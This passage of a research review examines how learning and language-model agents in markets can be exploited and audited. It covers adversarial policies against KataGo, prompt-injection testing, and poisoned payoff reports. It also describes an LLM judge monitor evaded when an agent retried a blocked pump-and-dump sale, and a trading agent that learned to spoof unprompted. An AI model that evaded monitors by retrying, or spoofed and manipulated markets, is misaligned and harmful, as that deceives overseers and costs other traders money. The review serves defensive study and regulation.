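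Repeated policy regret, an alternative to ordinary regret, compares what the learner earned with what it would have earned from another strategy if the opponent had responded to that strategy. The other strategy may change over time, as long as it changes slowly. This measure exposes some manipulation that ordinary regret misses. In the Up/Down game, the learner earned 0 and had no ordinary regret. It would have earned 5,500 by playing Left for 5,000 rounds and then Mid, which counts as a slowly changing strategy because it switches only once.

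No learner can keep this stronger regret low against every opponent. Liu and colleagues prove that low regret is possible only if the alternative strategy changes slowly and both it and the opponent have imperfect memory. An opponent with perfect memory could reward or punish the learner forever for its first move, leaving no second chance to find out which move was right. Their algorithms assume, more specifically, that the influence of old events fades exponentially. In one two-player version, once the last three rounds are fixed, anything earlier can change the probability of an action by only about 0.02 per cent.

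A deliberate adversary has no reason to forget so quickly. The calculation also requires knowing what the opponent would have done in situations that never arose, which a log of past play does not contain. Stronger regret guarantees are therefore most useful against rivals that merely adapt, such as other pricing programs with short memories.

### Sorting the results

In this table, a result "applies directly" if it covers the kinds of agents in deployment with no further assumption about how they learn. This does not mean that anyone has carried out the attack in a real market.

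| Result | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low ordinary regret does not show that an agent is safe from manipulation | Applies directly | The measure ignores how opponents would react, whatever kind of agent is playing |
| Pacing cannot guarantee every advertiser low regret | Applies directly | The proof covers efficient pacing methods in second-price auctions, including centrally coordinated ones, though only some markets cause the failure |
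| False orders mislead traders that read the order book | Applies directly | The trader only has to use the book; it need not be learning |
| False commentary shifts language-model agents' prices | Applies directly to the tested models | The experiments used such agents, but with fixed demand and identical firms |
| Low swap regret caps an opponent's gain at the Stackelberg value | Applies if checked | The payoffs must stay fixed, with no budgets or private information; the agent's record must show low swap regret |
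| Proportional pacing resists steering | Applies if checked | Item values must be independent over time, and the learner's must not be tiny compared with the opponent's |
| An opponent can earn more than the Stackelberg value from a mean-based learner | Applies if checked | The software must use such a rule, and the payoffs must suit the attack |
| A rival can map and exploit a frozen pricing algorithm | Applies if checked | The algorithm must respond the same way each time and go without retraining for long enough |
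| Leaked exploration shifts a seller's price or output | Applies if checked | The seller must learn from its own random tests, and a rival's moves must correlate with them in the same round |
| Falsifying one firm's payoffs shifts the whole market cheaply | Applies if checked | The adversary must control the reports and know the firm's payoffs, and play must converge |
| Count-based deception works on language-model agents | Not yet shown | Agents that see only totals fit the definition, but the proofs and simulations used simple learning rules |
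| Exploration leaks and low-cost payoff poisoning work on language-model agents | Not yet shown | The theorems require slope-based updates or convergence, which nobody has established for these agents |
| A few moving false neighbours can convert a whole network | Not yet shown for either kind | The theorem assumes a specific choice rule and may need an extremely long time |

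## Measuring how exploitable a learning agent is

Before letting a learning agent set prices or bids, its owner would want to know how much an adversary could gain from it or make it lose. That amount is the agent's exploitability, and it depends on the benchmark. Suppose firm 1 in the two-firm market has learned to produce 45 units when firm 2 produces 90. Its exploitability is zero relative to the Stackelberg value, because firm 2 earns exactly that value, but firm 1 loses 78.75 a day relative to the Nash equilibrium.

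A theorem about the learning rule can give an upper bound on exploitability. Training an opponent to beat the agent gives a lower bound, equal to what that opponent wins. With a log of past play, an evaluator can estimate the agent's regret in the market it actually faced.

### Turning a theorem into a number

An adversary can't do much better than its Stackelberg value V against a learner with low swap regret. Mansour and colleagues cite an algorithm whose total swap regret is of order √(TN log N) for N actions over T rounds with full feedback. With 10 actions, 10,000 rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, that is about 0.048 per round, ignoring constant factors. Hartline's bound includes a factor of 2, which raises the figure to 0.096. A simpler proof, which multiplies the bound on ordinary regret by the number of actions, gives a weaker bound of 0.30.

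Multiplying a learner's swap regret by C, the most an adversary can gain per unit of that regret, gives an upper bound on the learner's exploitability. In the Up/Down game, C is 2, because Right is within r of the learner's best reply only if the adversary plays Up with probability at least (1 − r)/2. The adversary then earns at most 2r. The learner's payoffs in that game span two units, so with three actions and 10,000 rounds, Hartline's bound on its swap regret is 0.073. The adversary can therefore average at most about 0.145 above V, compared with the 0.9 it earned from the learner that followed running totals.

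The cap is often too loose to be useful. With ten actions and C = 100, the cap on the adversary's gain is 9.6 per round, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Even with C = 2, the cap takes about 3.7 million rounds to fall to 0.01, or about 70 years if prices change every ten minutes.

Bandit feedback loosens the cap further. Hartline notes that the swap-regret method can be adapted to this case. Multiplying the bandit bound on ordinary regret, 0.126, by the ten actions gives a rough figure of 1.26. This is larger than the whole payoff range and falls to 0.1 only after about 1.6 million rounds. A sharper analysis might give a tighter bound. In zero-sum games, a bound on ordinary regret is enough to limit the adversary, so the caps after 10,000 rounds are 0.03 with full feedback and 0.126 with bandit feedback.

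These caps depend on the conditions described in earlier sections: fixed payoffs, no budgets or private information, honest payoff reports, and a random draw that stays private until everyone has acted. The owner must also know the adversary's payoffs, because V and C depend on them.

The code must also match the proof. Hartline describes a learner that adds a random bonus to each action's total payoff so far and plays the action with the highest result. If the learner draws the bonuses only once, at the start, the guarantee covers only payoffs fixed in advance. For the guarantee to hold against an opponent that reacts to its moves, the learner has to draw new bonuses every round. A programmer could easily miss this difference, and tests against opponents that don't react would not reveal it.

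### Training an opponent

In a small enough game, a computer can find the best possible opponent against a given player. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) does this for two simplified forms of poker. The best possible opponent would win only about 0.001 big blinds (a standard bet) per hand against a player built to be close to equilibrium.

Larger games have too many possible opponents to check them all, so testers train one opponent and measure how much it wins. The result is a lower bound on exploitability, since a better opponent might win more. Suppose a program plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A tester who tries only always playing rock and always playing scissors averages 0 and −0.25 points a round and finds nothing to exploit, although always playing paper would average 0.25.

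The same problem arises with learners. In the Up/Down game, a tester who tried every fixed mix of Up and Down against the learner that keeps running totals would never average noticeably more than 0. Only an opponent that changes its strategy partway through can earn 0.9.

A strong opponent isn't necessarily good at finding weaknesses. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) tests agents that learned a game by copying expert moves. Such an agent may do well against a game solver but fail once an opponent forces it into unfamiliar positions, so the paper builds a separate opponent to do this. Knowing how closely an agent copies the experts isn't enough to determine how exploitable it is, either. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) shows that once the copying is slightly inexact, finding the tightest lower bound on exploitability from the size of the error is computationally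 intractable.

### Attacks on Go programs

The best-known tests of this kind are attacks on programs that play the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) built on earlier work in which Gleave and others trained opponents to beat simulated humanoids. Those humanoids performed below human level, so it was unclear whether much stronger agents would have similar weaknesses.

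Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, by training an adversary in games against a frozen copy of it. The adversary could not read KataGo's weights, but when planning a move it could query KataGo's network to predict the reply. When KataGo played without search, the first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games by tricking KataGo into ending them early while KataGo was behind. Training this adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

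The researchers then patched this weakness and ran the attack again. The second adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and captured it. It won 95.7 per cent of games against the patched version, even when KataGo used enough search to play far better than any human. Yet the adversaries lost to amateurs. KataGo's record against good players therefore did not show how easily an opponent could exploit it.

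Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: training on example positions from the attack, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. The first two largely stopped the attacks used in training, but new adversaries won up to 92, 90 and 78 per cent of games against the three defences respectively. The table shows how the results vary with the adversary and with how much the victim searches before each move.

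| Victim | Adversary | Victim's search steps per move | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on examples, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on examples, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on examples, May 2024 | Larger ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
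| After nine rounds of defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The separately trained adversary won only 4 per cent of games against the nine-round defence, but the final adversary of the series won 42 per cent against the same victim, even when the victim searched 16 times as much. A tester who had only the first of these adversaries might have concluded that the defence was safe with enough search. Within the series, the adversaries in rounds five, six and eight also did fairly badly against the victims they had trained to beat, yet the final adversary beat all of those victims. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

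Playing more games against the same adversary does not solve this problem. If an adversary loses 1,000 games in a row to an agent, its true win rate is probably below 0.3 per cent, but a different adversary could still beat that agent in most games.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any single known attack took little computing power. In the alternating rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the victim against them. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead, though they did not test this in Go. In another game, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that an agent trained alone was easier to exploit than almost all the agents selected from methods that train against other players.

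### Newer tests and their costs

Testers can tighten the lower bound on exploitability by trying different kinds of opponents. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three opponents separately against the same frozen agents and reports the highest gain as a lower bound. Ideally, testers should re-evaluate the best opponent in new games, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck.

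*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained opponents against successive frozen versions of an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In a three-player game, the opponent's winnings fell to about 0.25 units a round against the later versions. This drop doesn't show whether the agent became harder to exploit or only harder for that type of opponent to learn to exploit.

All these tests used frozen agents, which makes the opponent's job easier. A learner has to keep learning during the test, and the tester has to restart it for each trial. *Mean-Field Diffuser* gave each opponent 50,000 practice runs. If each run against a pricing learner took 10,000 rounds, that would be 500 million rounds. This is feasible in a fast simulation but not in a live market, so the result would depend on how accurately the simulation represents the market.

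In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), attack and defence programs for a driving system and a humanoid robot adapted to each other over eight generations. New attacks beat earlier defences, the defenders partly recovered, and some failures persisted. The humanoid experiment also ran each attack with no defence in place and excluded any that had no effect, because a defence would otherwise get credit for surviving a harmless attack. The paper reports only one run per platform, so another run might have gone differently.

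### Estimating regret from a log

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose that regulators audit pricing software using logs from its deployment. They argue that tests before deployment cannot cover all the conditions the software will meet, and that software can behave well during a test and differently afterwards, as in the Volkswagen emissions scandal. They aim to detect collusion, but the quantity they estimate, swap regret (which they call calibrated regret), also bounds how much an adversary can have gained.

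For each round, the log must contain the price the software posted, the quantity sold, and the probability the software assigned to each possible price. Suppose a seller with a unit cost of 1 can charge 3 or 5 and chooses 5 with probability 0.9 in each of ten rounds, while demand stays constant. Like a bandit learner, the auditor divides the quantity sold in each round by the probability of that round's price.

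| Price | Rounds posted | Share of customers who bought | Credit per posted round | Average over ten rounds | Estimated profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9/0.1 = 9 | 0.9 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.80 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.4 | 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 | 0.4 | 4 × 0.4 = 1.60 |

If the software had charged 3 whenever it chose 5, it would have earned 0.2 more in nine-tenths of the rounds, so its estimated swap regret is 0.18 per round.

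This estimate is correct only because the seller happened to post the low price exactly once, which had a 39 per cent chance of happening. There was a 35 per cent chance that the seller would never post it, and the switch would then have appeared to lose 1.60 a round. There was also a 19 per cent chance that the seller would post it twice, and the switch would then have appeared to gain 1.96 a round. The estimates are right on average, but ten rounds are far too few for any one of them to be reliable.

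Realistic logs have the same problem on a larger scale. If the software posts a certain price 1 per cent of the time, 10,000 rounds provide only about 100 observations of that price. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the standard error of its estimated average payoff can be as high as 0.1, and reducing that to 0.01 takes a million rounds.

The formula that Hartline and colleagues use gives a much wider margin of error, because it allows for the worst case across all prices at once. With ten prices, a minimum probability of 1 per cent for each and 95 per cent confidence, the margin after 10,000 rounds is 41 times the highest possible price. It shrinks to 0.05 only after 6.8 billion rounds. Exploration can also increase the seller's regret, by as much as 0.1 if the seller chooses a price at random in a tenth of all rounds. That is twice the 0.05 that an auditor might set as a target.

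### Prices nobody tried and costs nobody knows

If the seller never charges 3, its log does not show how many customers would have bought at that price. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) therefore uses pessimistic regret, the highest regret consistent with the log. In the example, every customer might have bought at 3, for a profit of 2 instead of 1.60, so the pessimistic regret is 0.40. If only 70 per cent would have bought, the profit would have been 1.40 and the seller was right to charge 5. The auditor cannot tell these cases apart, so an honest seller may fail the audit. The paper proves that no fixed formula can accurately estimate regret from every possible log.

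The auditor may not know the seller's cost either. Both the 2024 and the 2025 methods use whichever plausible cost makes the seller's regret lowest. At a unit cost of 1.4, the seller in the example would earn 1.44 from either price and have no regret. A seller whose true cost is 1 would therefore pass if the auditor considered 1.4 plausible. In the 2025 paper's simulations, some Q-learning sellers with prices above the competitive level could pass in this way.

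Checking only ordinary regret would miss more manipulation. The 2025 paper constructs a market in which one seller manipulates a mean-based learner into charging high prices for a substantial share of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than they would in any correlated equilibrium, yet their ordinary regret tends to zero. This outcome would be impossible if both sellers had low swap regret. An auditor has to check the swap regret of the suspected manipulator as well as its target, because a target with low swap regret can still be manipulated into high prices.

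Even a perfect audit describes only one run of the software. In an example from the 2025 paper, a seller tosses a coin to decide whether to use a collusive algorithm or a competitive one. If the seller uses the competitive one, the log shows no collusion, but the log of the next run may.

### Corrupted logs

A small change to a log can reverse the result of an audit. If someone changes the sales figure for the single round at a price of 3 from 0.9 to 0.7, the estimated profit at that price falls from 1.80 to 1.40, and the estimated swap regret falls from 0.18 to 0.02. The change affects one entry in ten, but that entry is counted ten times because the price was rarely used.

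Hartline and colleagues (2024) say that a seller can use cryptography to prove that it drew its prices from the logged probabilities. This proof would not verify the sales figures, but an auditor could compare them with payment records kept by someone else, especially for rarely used prices.

If an adversary has corrupted the payoffs the learner sees, the log contains the same false figures. In the earlier poisoning example, an audit of firm 1's reports would therefore find no regret. Payment records would reveal the attack only in rounds when firm 1 tried other quantities.

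An exploration leak misleads the auditor in a similar way, even though the log contains no false entries. The auditor's method assumes that demand in each round does not depend on the learner's random draw. If a rival reacts to that draw within the round, the auditor's estimates have the same bias as the learner's, and an audit of the deceived firm's log would find almost no regret.

### What one agent's log cannot show

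Two agents can jointly exploit a third party while each agent's log looks normal on its own. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) study bidders whose bids are correlated. If two bids are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the higher one averages 2/3 when they are independent but 1/2 when they are always identical. An auctioneer who receives the highest bid therefore loses a quarter of the revenue on average, even though the distribution of each bidder's bids is unchanged.

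Xu and colleagues prove that if the shared influence on the bids is fresh in each round, no test of one bidder's history can detect it. A regret audit may also fail, because honest bids already vary in ways that cause some regret. In their simulations, correlation between the bids did not raise that regret further, and they conjecture that this holds in general. Bids from agents built on the same language model were slightly correlated (0.053), while those from agents built on different models had almost no correlation.

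Comparing several logs can reveal such a pattern, but honest bids may also be correlated. In 24 days of auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, keeping a test's false-alarm rate to 5 per cent would have required a correlation threshold of about 0.5 to 0.8. Requiring the agents to be fully independent is not a simple solution, because Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) prove in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that in some games, when one learner has no swap regret and the other belongs to a broad class of gradual learners, their play inevitably creates information that at least one of them could use.

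### An argument for deployment

Suppose the owner of a low-swap-regret learner wants to deploy it in a market with the same payoffs as the Up/Down game. The owner has a theorem, has trained opponents against the learner in simulation, and has a log of 10,000 rounds from a trial. The owner uses the log to estimate a swap regret of 0.02, with a margin of error of 0.03. The true swap regret is therefore probably at most 0.05, which would limit the adversary's gain to 0.10.

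| Evidence | Adversary's gain above V, per round | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | At most 0.145 | Every adversary, over 10,000 rounds, if the theorem's conditions hold |
| Trained opponents | At least 0.03 | The tested version of the learner, in the simulation |
| Log | At most 0.10 | What opponents actually gained during the trial, if the log is accurate |

Comparing the results can expose mistakes. If a trained opponent gained 0.3 per round, either the code would not match the theorem or the simulation would violate one of the theorem's conditions. If the log showed a swap regret of 0.2, above the theoretical bound of 0.073, the real market would differ from the model in some way. The owner could also repeat the log estimate regularly after deployment.

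The argument is weakest where all the evidence shares an assumption. The owner needs the adversary's payoffs to calculate V and C, and a wrong guess affects both caps. If the theorem and the simulation both leave out a rival that reacts within the round, the log will not reveal the omission. A good trial log may also mean only that nobody attacked. An adversary can also choose a route the owner did not consider, and *Position* (2025), a paper on why certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, notes that an attacker needs only one undefended route.

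Language-model agents are harder to defend with this argument because no theorem bounds their swap regret, so their operators have to rely on testing and logs. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, searches for new attacks against whatever defence is in place, so a fixed list of past attacks would be too easy a test. The strongest defences it measured restrict where the inputs to an agent's actions can come from, rather than recognising malicious text. Auditing is also difficult because such an agent normally outputs a price without the probabilities behind it. The operator can estimate them by giving the same model the same prompt many times, but if the model never outputs some of the prices, the auditor has to use pessimistic regret instead. When the developer updates the model, the operator has to repeat the tests and start a new log.

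## Limits on agents and rules for markets

Testing can miss the one opponent that knows how to exploit an agent. A hard limit on the agent's actions caps its loss no matter who the opponent is or what the agent has learned, provided that software outside the agent enforces the limit. Such limits also block some honest trades. Market operators and lawmakers can add rules too, but some of these weaken one kind of manipulation while making another easier.

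### Caps on orders and output

Suppose a purchasing agent can buy at most 50 units per order, can pay at most 2 above a reference price of 100 per unit, and shuts down after 20 orders until a person restarts it. However badly an adversary misleads it, the agent can overpay by at most 50 × 2 × 20 = 2,000 before a person checks it. This bound depends on a reliable reference price. If the reference is the last trade and the limit is 2 per cent above it, an adversary can raise the price in steps, and ten such steps compound to about 22 per cent.

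In the two-firm market, firm 1 could set a minimum for its own output. The table assumes that firm 2 knows about this minimum and, where it commits, picks its most profitable output.

| | Firm 1 makes | Firm 2 makes | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest equilibrium | 60 | 60 | 180 | 180 |
| Firm 2 commits, no floor | 45 | 90 | 101.25 | 202.5 |
| Firm 2 commits, floor of 55 | 55 | 70 | 151.25 | 192.5 |
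| Demand constant falls from 10 to 4, no floor | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Demand constant falls from 10 to 4, floor of 55 | 55 | 2.5 | 6.9 | 0.3 |

With the floor, firm 2 has no reason to make more than 70 units, because firm 1 won't cut its output any further. Firm 1's loss relative to the equilibrium shrinks from 78.75 a day to 28.75. A floor of 60 would remove firm 2's gain, but to set it, firm 1 would need to know the equilibrium, which it is using a learner to find. But when demand really does collapse, the floor forces firm 1 to oversupply the market, as the last two rows show.

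In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested how order checks affect an honest trader. Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as a market maker on a simulated exchange, and software checked each order before it reached the market. The checks cut the quantity that the agent both bought and sold by about 15 per cent. A limit on how many price levels the agent could quote at caused most of the rejections, and the cap on its total waiting orders caused few, so an operator might recover much of the lost trade by relaxing the price-level limit. The checks may also harm other traders. Gu and colleagues found that spoofing did less harm when a market maker posted many orders, so checks that make honest market makers quote less could leave a market easier to spoof.

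### Checking reports against a second source

Order caps may never take effect against an adversary that falsifies profit reports, because the attack doesn't require the agent to place any unusual order. Checking the reports against an independent record limits the attack. Suppose firm 1 discards any report that differs from its payment records by more than 1, and explores by making 4 units more or less than its base output. False reports can then distort its slope estimate by at most 1/4. At worst, firm 1 acts as if each unit cost 0.25 more to make, and its output settles at 56.7 units instead of 60. Without this check, its output fell to 46.7 in the earlier poisoning example.

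The tolerance has to be small compared with the exploration. If firm 1 explored by only 1 unit, the same tolerance would allow a slope error of 1, as large as in the original attack. But a strict tolerance would make firm 1 throw away some true reports and learn more slowly, because payment records arrive late and refunds change them.

Two sources that copy the same feed give no more protection than one. Commentary is harder to check than profit. An owner can compare a remark about weak demand with its own sales, but only after those sales happen.

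### Stopping and falling back

In the sale described earlier, the seller gave items away for 8,000 days, then charged 10, and left the buyer with no net gain. Suppose the buyer instead stops buying once its total gain has fallen 500 below its peak. It gains 11,200 during the free period. At a price of 10 it then loses an average of 8.6 a day, so it stops after about 59 days and keeps roughly 10,700. The seller collects about 590 instead of 13,330.

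Bad luck can trigger the same rule without any manipulation. Suppose an agent earns 1 a day on average, with a standard deviation of 20 and independent daily results. By the usual formula for a random walk with drift, it falls 500 below its peak about once every 1,700 days. Halving the permitted loss to 250 makes false alarms about seven times as frequent, or about one every 250 days.

The choice of fallback matters as much as the trigger. If firm 1 responded to losses by ceasing production, firm 2 would have an incentive to cause them, because it would then earn the monopoly profit of 405. If firm 1 instead fell back on making 60 units a day, firm 2 could do no better than make 60 itself. Unlike a frozen algorithm, which still reacts to prices, a constant output has no reactions for a rival to map, but it goes out of date when costs or demand change. Cancelling a trading agent's waiting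 orders still leaves it with the shares it already holds, and selling them all at once could cost more than the manipulation did.

### Showing less of the order book

An exchange can make false orders harder to use by publishing only the best prices. In the earlier order book example, other traders could not then see the spoofer's bid one step below the best price, so they would not react to it. The spoofer would have to bid at the best price, where anyone could sell it 200 units it did not want.

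Hiding orders doesn't completely remove the incentive to manipulate. Cartea and colleagues found that trading on Nasdaq varies with the balance of buy and sell orders at the best prices alone, and that a market maker could profit from shifting that balance even though the large order it used to do so might trade. Hiding orders also takes true information away from honest traders, who generally earned more in Wang and Wellman's simulations when they could learn from the order book.

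### Trading in batches

A market that trades in batches collects orders or prices for a fixed period and then puts them all into effect at once. Batching mainly makes it harder for a rival to exploit a seller's price tests, because the rival cannot react to a test until it has ended. Simulations by Tang and colleagues support this, since a delay of only one round brought play back to near the honest equilibrium.

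Batches help less against spoofing if the exchange displays orders while it collects them and lets traders cancel them before the deadline. A spoofer could post a false bid, wait for others to raise theirs, and then cancel. Keeping orders secret until the batch clears would prevent this, but would also hide real demand.

Acting simultaneously can have the side effect of helping learning algorithms keep prices high. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, point to Western Australia, where petrol stations have had to change their prices simultaneously once a day since 2001. Most academic studies of the scheme find evidence of higher prices and tacit collusion.

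### Random update times

Conjeaud and colleagues simulated two Q-learning sellers in a market with the demand formula from Lee and Park's pricing experiment. Each seller updates its price at random moments. Whenever one does, the other updates at the same time with probability q, so they always update together when q = 1 and update independently when q = 0.

In the first version, the sellers ignore their rival's price. They reached high prices when q was large but hardly at all when q was small. When the sellers update jointly, both cut prices, see their profits shrink, and return to high prices at the same time. When they update separately, the first seller to raise its price loses customers to the other and has to lower it again.

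Collusion also depends on what sellers can see. Sellers that responded to the rival's average price since their own last update needed a high q to collude, but those that saw the rival's current price colluded strongly even at q = 0. Random timing is therefore a weak remedy in markets where software can read competitors' prices at any time, as it can on most shopping sites. Conjeaud and colleagues suggest that platforms could give sellers average prices over time instead of current ones. They accept that less transparency harms consumers, and would prefer to restrict how sellers collect price data.

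These simulations test collusion between two learners, not one firm's attempt to steer another. Random timing should help against an adversary that relies on a schedule. A repricing service quoted by Conjeaud and colleagues advises sellers to make their most aggressive moves during rivals' off-hours, and a rival with random update times has no predictable off-hours. But an adversary that waits for each price change and then reacts can still copy a price test or map a frozen algorithm, though it has to wait longer.

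### Verified identities

Identity checks work against a seller with many names, like the one in Karten and colleagues' used-car market. If the marketplace tied every account to a verified owner, the owner's bad record would carry over to each new name. The benefit might be modest where buyers are already careful, as they were in that experiment. Verification also wouldn't stop an owner who can register several companies.

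Tools for limiting AI agents are still new. Mao and colleagues describe ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, as combining identity checks with spending limits and a way to revoke an agent's authority. It was still a draft in early 2026 and was little used. The spending limit would cap losses even if the identity check failed.

Publishing identities could help attackers, who do better if they know which model their victim runs on. A market operator can avoid this by recording identities without publishing them. EU trading rules already contain a similar arrangement. A broker that gives clients direct access to an exchange must assign each one a unique code. If a client passes the access on to its own customers, the broker must be able to tell those customers' orders apart but does not have to know who the customers are.

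### Manipulation spread over several agents

A check that looks at each order separately will not catch a scheme in which one agent creates an asset, a second praises it, a third buys it, and the first then sells. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Your Agent Says Yes*, using a simulated cryptocurrency exchange with ten agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave some of the agents adversarial roles. For example, they instructed a wealthy agent to launch a token, recruit a promoter, attract small investors and plan its exit.

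In four of the eight runs, a language model reviewed each financial request before it could go through and allowed, flagged or blocked it. Only a block stopped the request. The model received the requesting agent's recent memory and up to five messages that agent had sent, but not the other agents' messages. The table shows the requests the model classed as suspicious.

| Suspected manipulation | Requests | Blocked |
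|---|---|---|
| Pump-and-dump (promoting an asset in order to sell it) | 452 | 45.8% |
| Draining the money that lets others sell | 509 | 27.1% |
| Deceptive messages | 156 | 12.8% |
| Coordinated manipulation | 961 | 11.2% |
| Trading with oneself to fake activity | 745 | 4.0% |
| Spoofing | 41 | 0% |
| Trading ahead of others' orders | 14 | 0% |

In these figures, the judge intervened most often when the suspicious act was visible in the request itself, such as a large sale by a token's creator. The figures are not detection rates, because the same judge chose both the category and the verdict.

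In one run, the wealthy agent launched a token called MOON and held about 35 million units. It privately asked the promoter to build momentum, and the promoter publicly predicted a three- to fivefold rise while privately planning to sell early. A small investor bought 1.77 million units, citing the promoter's advice. The judge then blocked sales by the wealthy agent and the promoter, but they announced the sales anyway. The investor saw the announcements and sold half its holding, so messages about trades that never took place still changed its behaviour.

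Much later, the wealthy agent tried to sell four more times, and the judge blocked each attempt. The judge flagged the fifth request but did not block it, and by the end of that round the agent's 35 million units were gone. The records do not prove that this request emptied the account or that anyone lost money. But the judge ruled on each request separately, so four refusals in a row did not make the fifth attempt any harder.

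Li and colleagues conclude that a blocked request should stay on record as an unresolved risk, so that later checks can track it across retries, accounts and assets. A monitor that links agents in this way will also flag some of the victims. The judge flagged the small investor's sale as a possible pump-and-dump. Honest traders who follow the same tip also look coordinated, so a system that blocked everyone connected to an episode could block the people it was meant to protect.

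Monitoring of this kind needs someone who can see all the agents, but a broker sees only its own clients and an exchange sees only its own orders. If the organisers used different brokers and planned the scheme by private message, no single broker or exchange would have the full record.

### Spoofing bans and trading controls

US and EU law both ban spoofing but define the offence differently. The US Commodity Exchange Act, as amended in 2010, defines spoofing in futures and related markets as bidding or offering with intent to cancel before execution. For shares, US authorities rely on broader bans on fraud and manipulation. Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation bans orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. It expressly covers orders that algorithms place and cancel.

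The difference matters for an agent like Byrd's, which learned to spoof without instructions. Under the US definition, a prosecutor would have to identify someone who intended the orders to be cancelled, perhaps an owner who saw the pattern and left the software running. The EU ban depends on the signal the orders send, so a firm can breach it even if nobody planned the spoofing.

EU law also regulates how firms run trading algorithms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), or RTS 6 for short, requires investment firms to:

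- test algorithms in an environment separate from live trading, and set limits on prices, order sizes, positions and venues before deployment
- block orders outside set price ranges or above maximum sizes, limit the number of messages, and disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a staff member re-enables it
- be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately, and know which algorithm, trader or client sent each one
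- raise alerts about disorderly trading within five seconds, and run automated surveillance for market manipulation
- reconcile their own trading logs with records from exchanges, brokers and other partners

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) places matching duties on exchanges, which must have policies for managing volatility, for their members' kill switches and for suspending a member's access.

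The required tests can miss the weaknesses described in earlier sections. The annual stress test uses twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months. Firms must also simulate cyber-attacks every year to test the security of their computers. A firm could pass both tests without facing an opponent trained to exploit its strategy.

In February 2026 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published a non-binding briefing on how supervisors should apply these rules. It lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which firms should consider new tests, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change. This warning applies to online learners, which change after every trade. The briefing doesn't specify how many updates can pass before a firm must test again, so each firm has to choose its own threshold, such as a maximum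 drift from the version it last tested.

ESMA also expects firms to apply size limits both to a whole order and to the pieces software splits it into, and says traders should not be able to override a hard limit on their own. It notes that the EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk, although the list of high-risk uses is open to annual review.

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Market Access Rule of 2010 places similar duties on brokers. A broker with access to an exchange must have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look erroneous in price or size. The broker must control these limits itself rather than leave them to the client whose algorithm is trading.

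All of these controls apply to financial markets. Online shops that use pricing agents and consumers who use shopping agents have no comparable duty to include a kill switch, so any limits they set on their agents are voluntary.

### Steering a rival's prices without an agreement

Competition law covers online shops but mostly targets agreements between firms. In adversarial collusion, one firm raises prices by steering the algorithm of a rival, who may never know this is happening. Rocher and colleagues note that European court judgments give firms considerable freedom to set their own prices if they do not coordinate, and that US Department of Justice officials have suggested that algorithmic collusion is legal without an agreement.

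They see two ways EU law might still apply. If the rival discovered the manipulation and let it continue, a court might treat the two firms' conduct as a concerted practice, which Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits. If the steering firm were dominant, designing software to maximise shared profits might count as an abuse, because it gives competitors less reason to become more efficient. The first route gives the rival's owner a reason not to investigate its unusually good profits, since it has less to fear from the law if it doesn't.

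US law has a similar gap. Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, while section 2 can apply to a single firm, but only if it has monopoly power or is close to gaining it. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers using a pricing algorithm shared by two or more firms in an agreement that restrains trade, and coercing others to adopt prices the algorithm recommends. It does not cover a firm that uses its own software to steer a rival's separate algorithm.

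Rocher and colleagues suggest that regulators could presume that software designed to maximise joint profits is unlawful, and let the firm argue otherwise. Regulators would have to inspect the software's objective to apply this rule, and a firm could avoid the presumption by giving its software a different objective that produces the same result. In the price-setting market that Tang, Javed and colleagues studied, one firm pursued only a modest profit target for itself by copying its rival's price tests, and both firms gained at buyers' expense.
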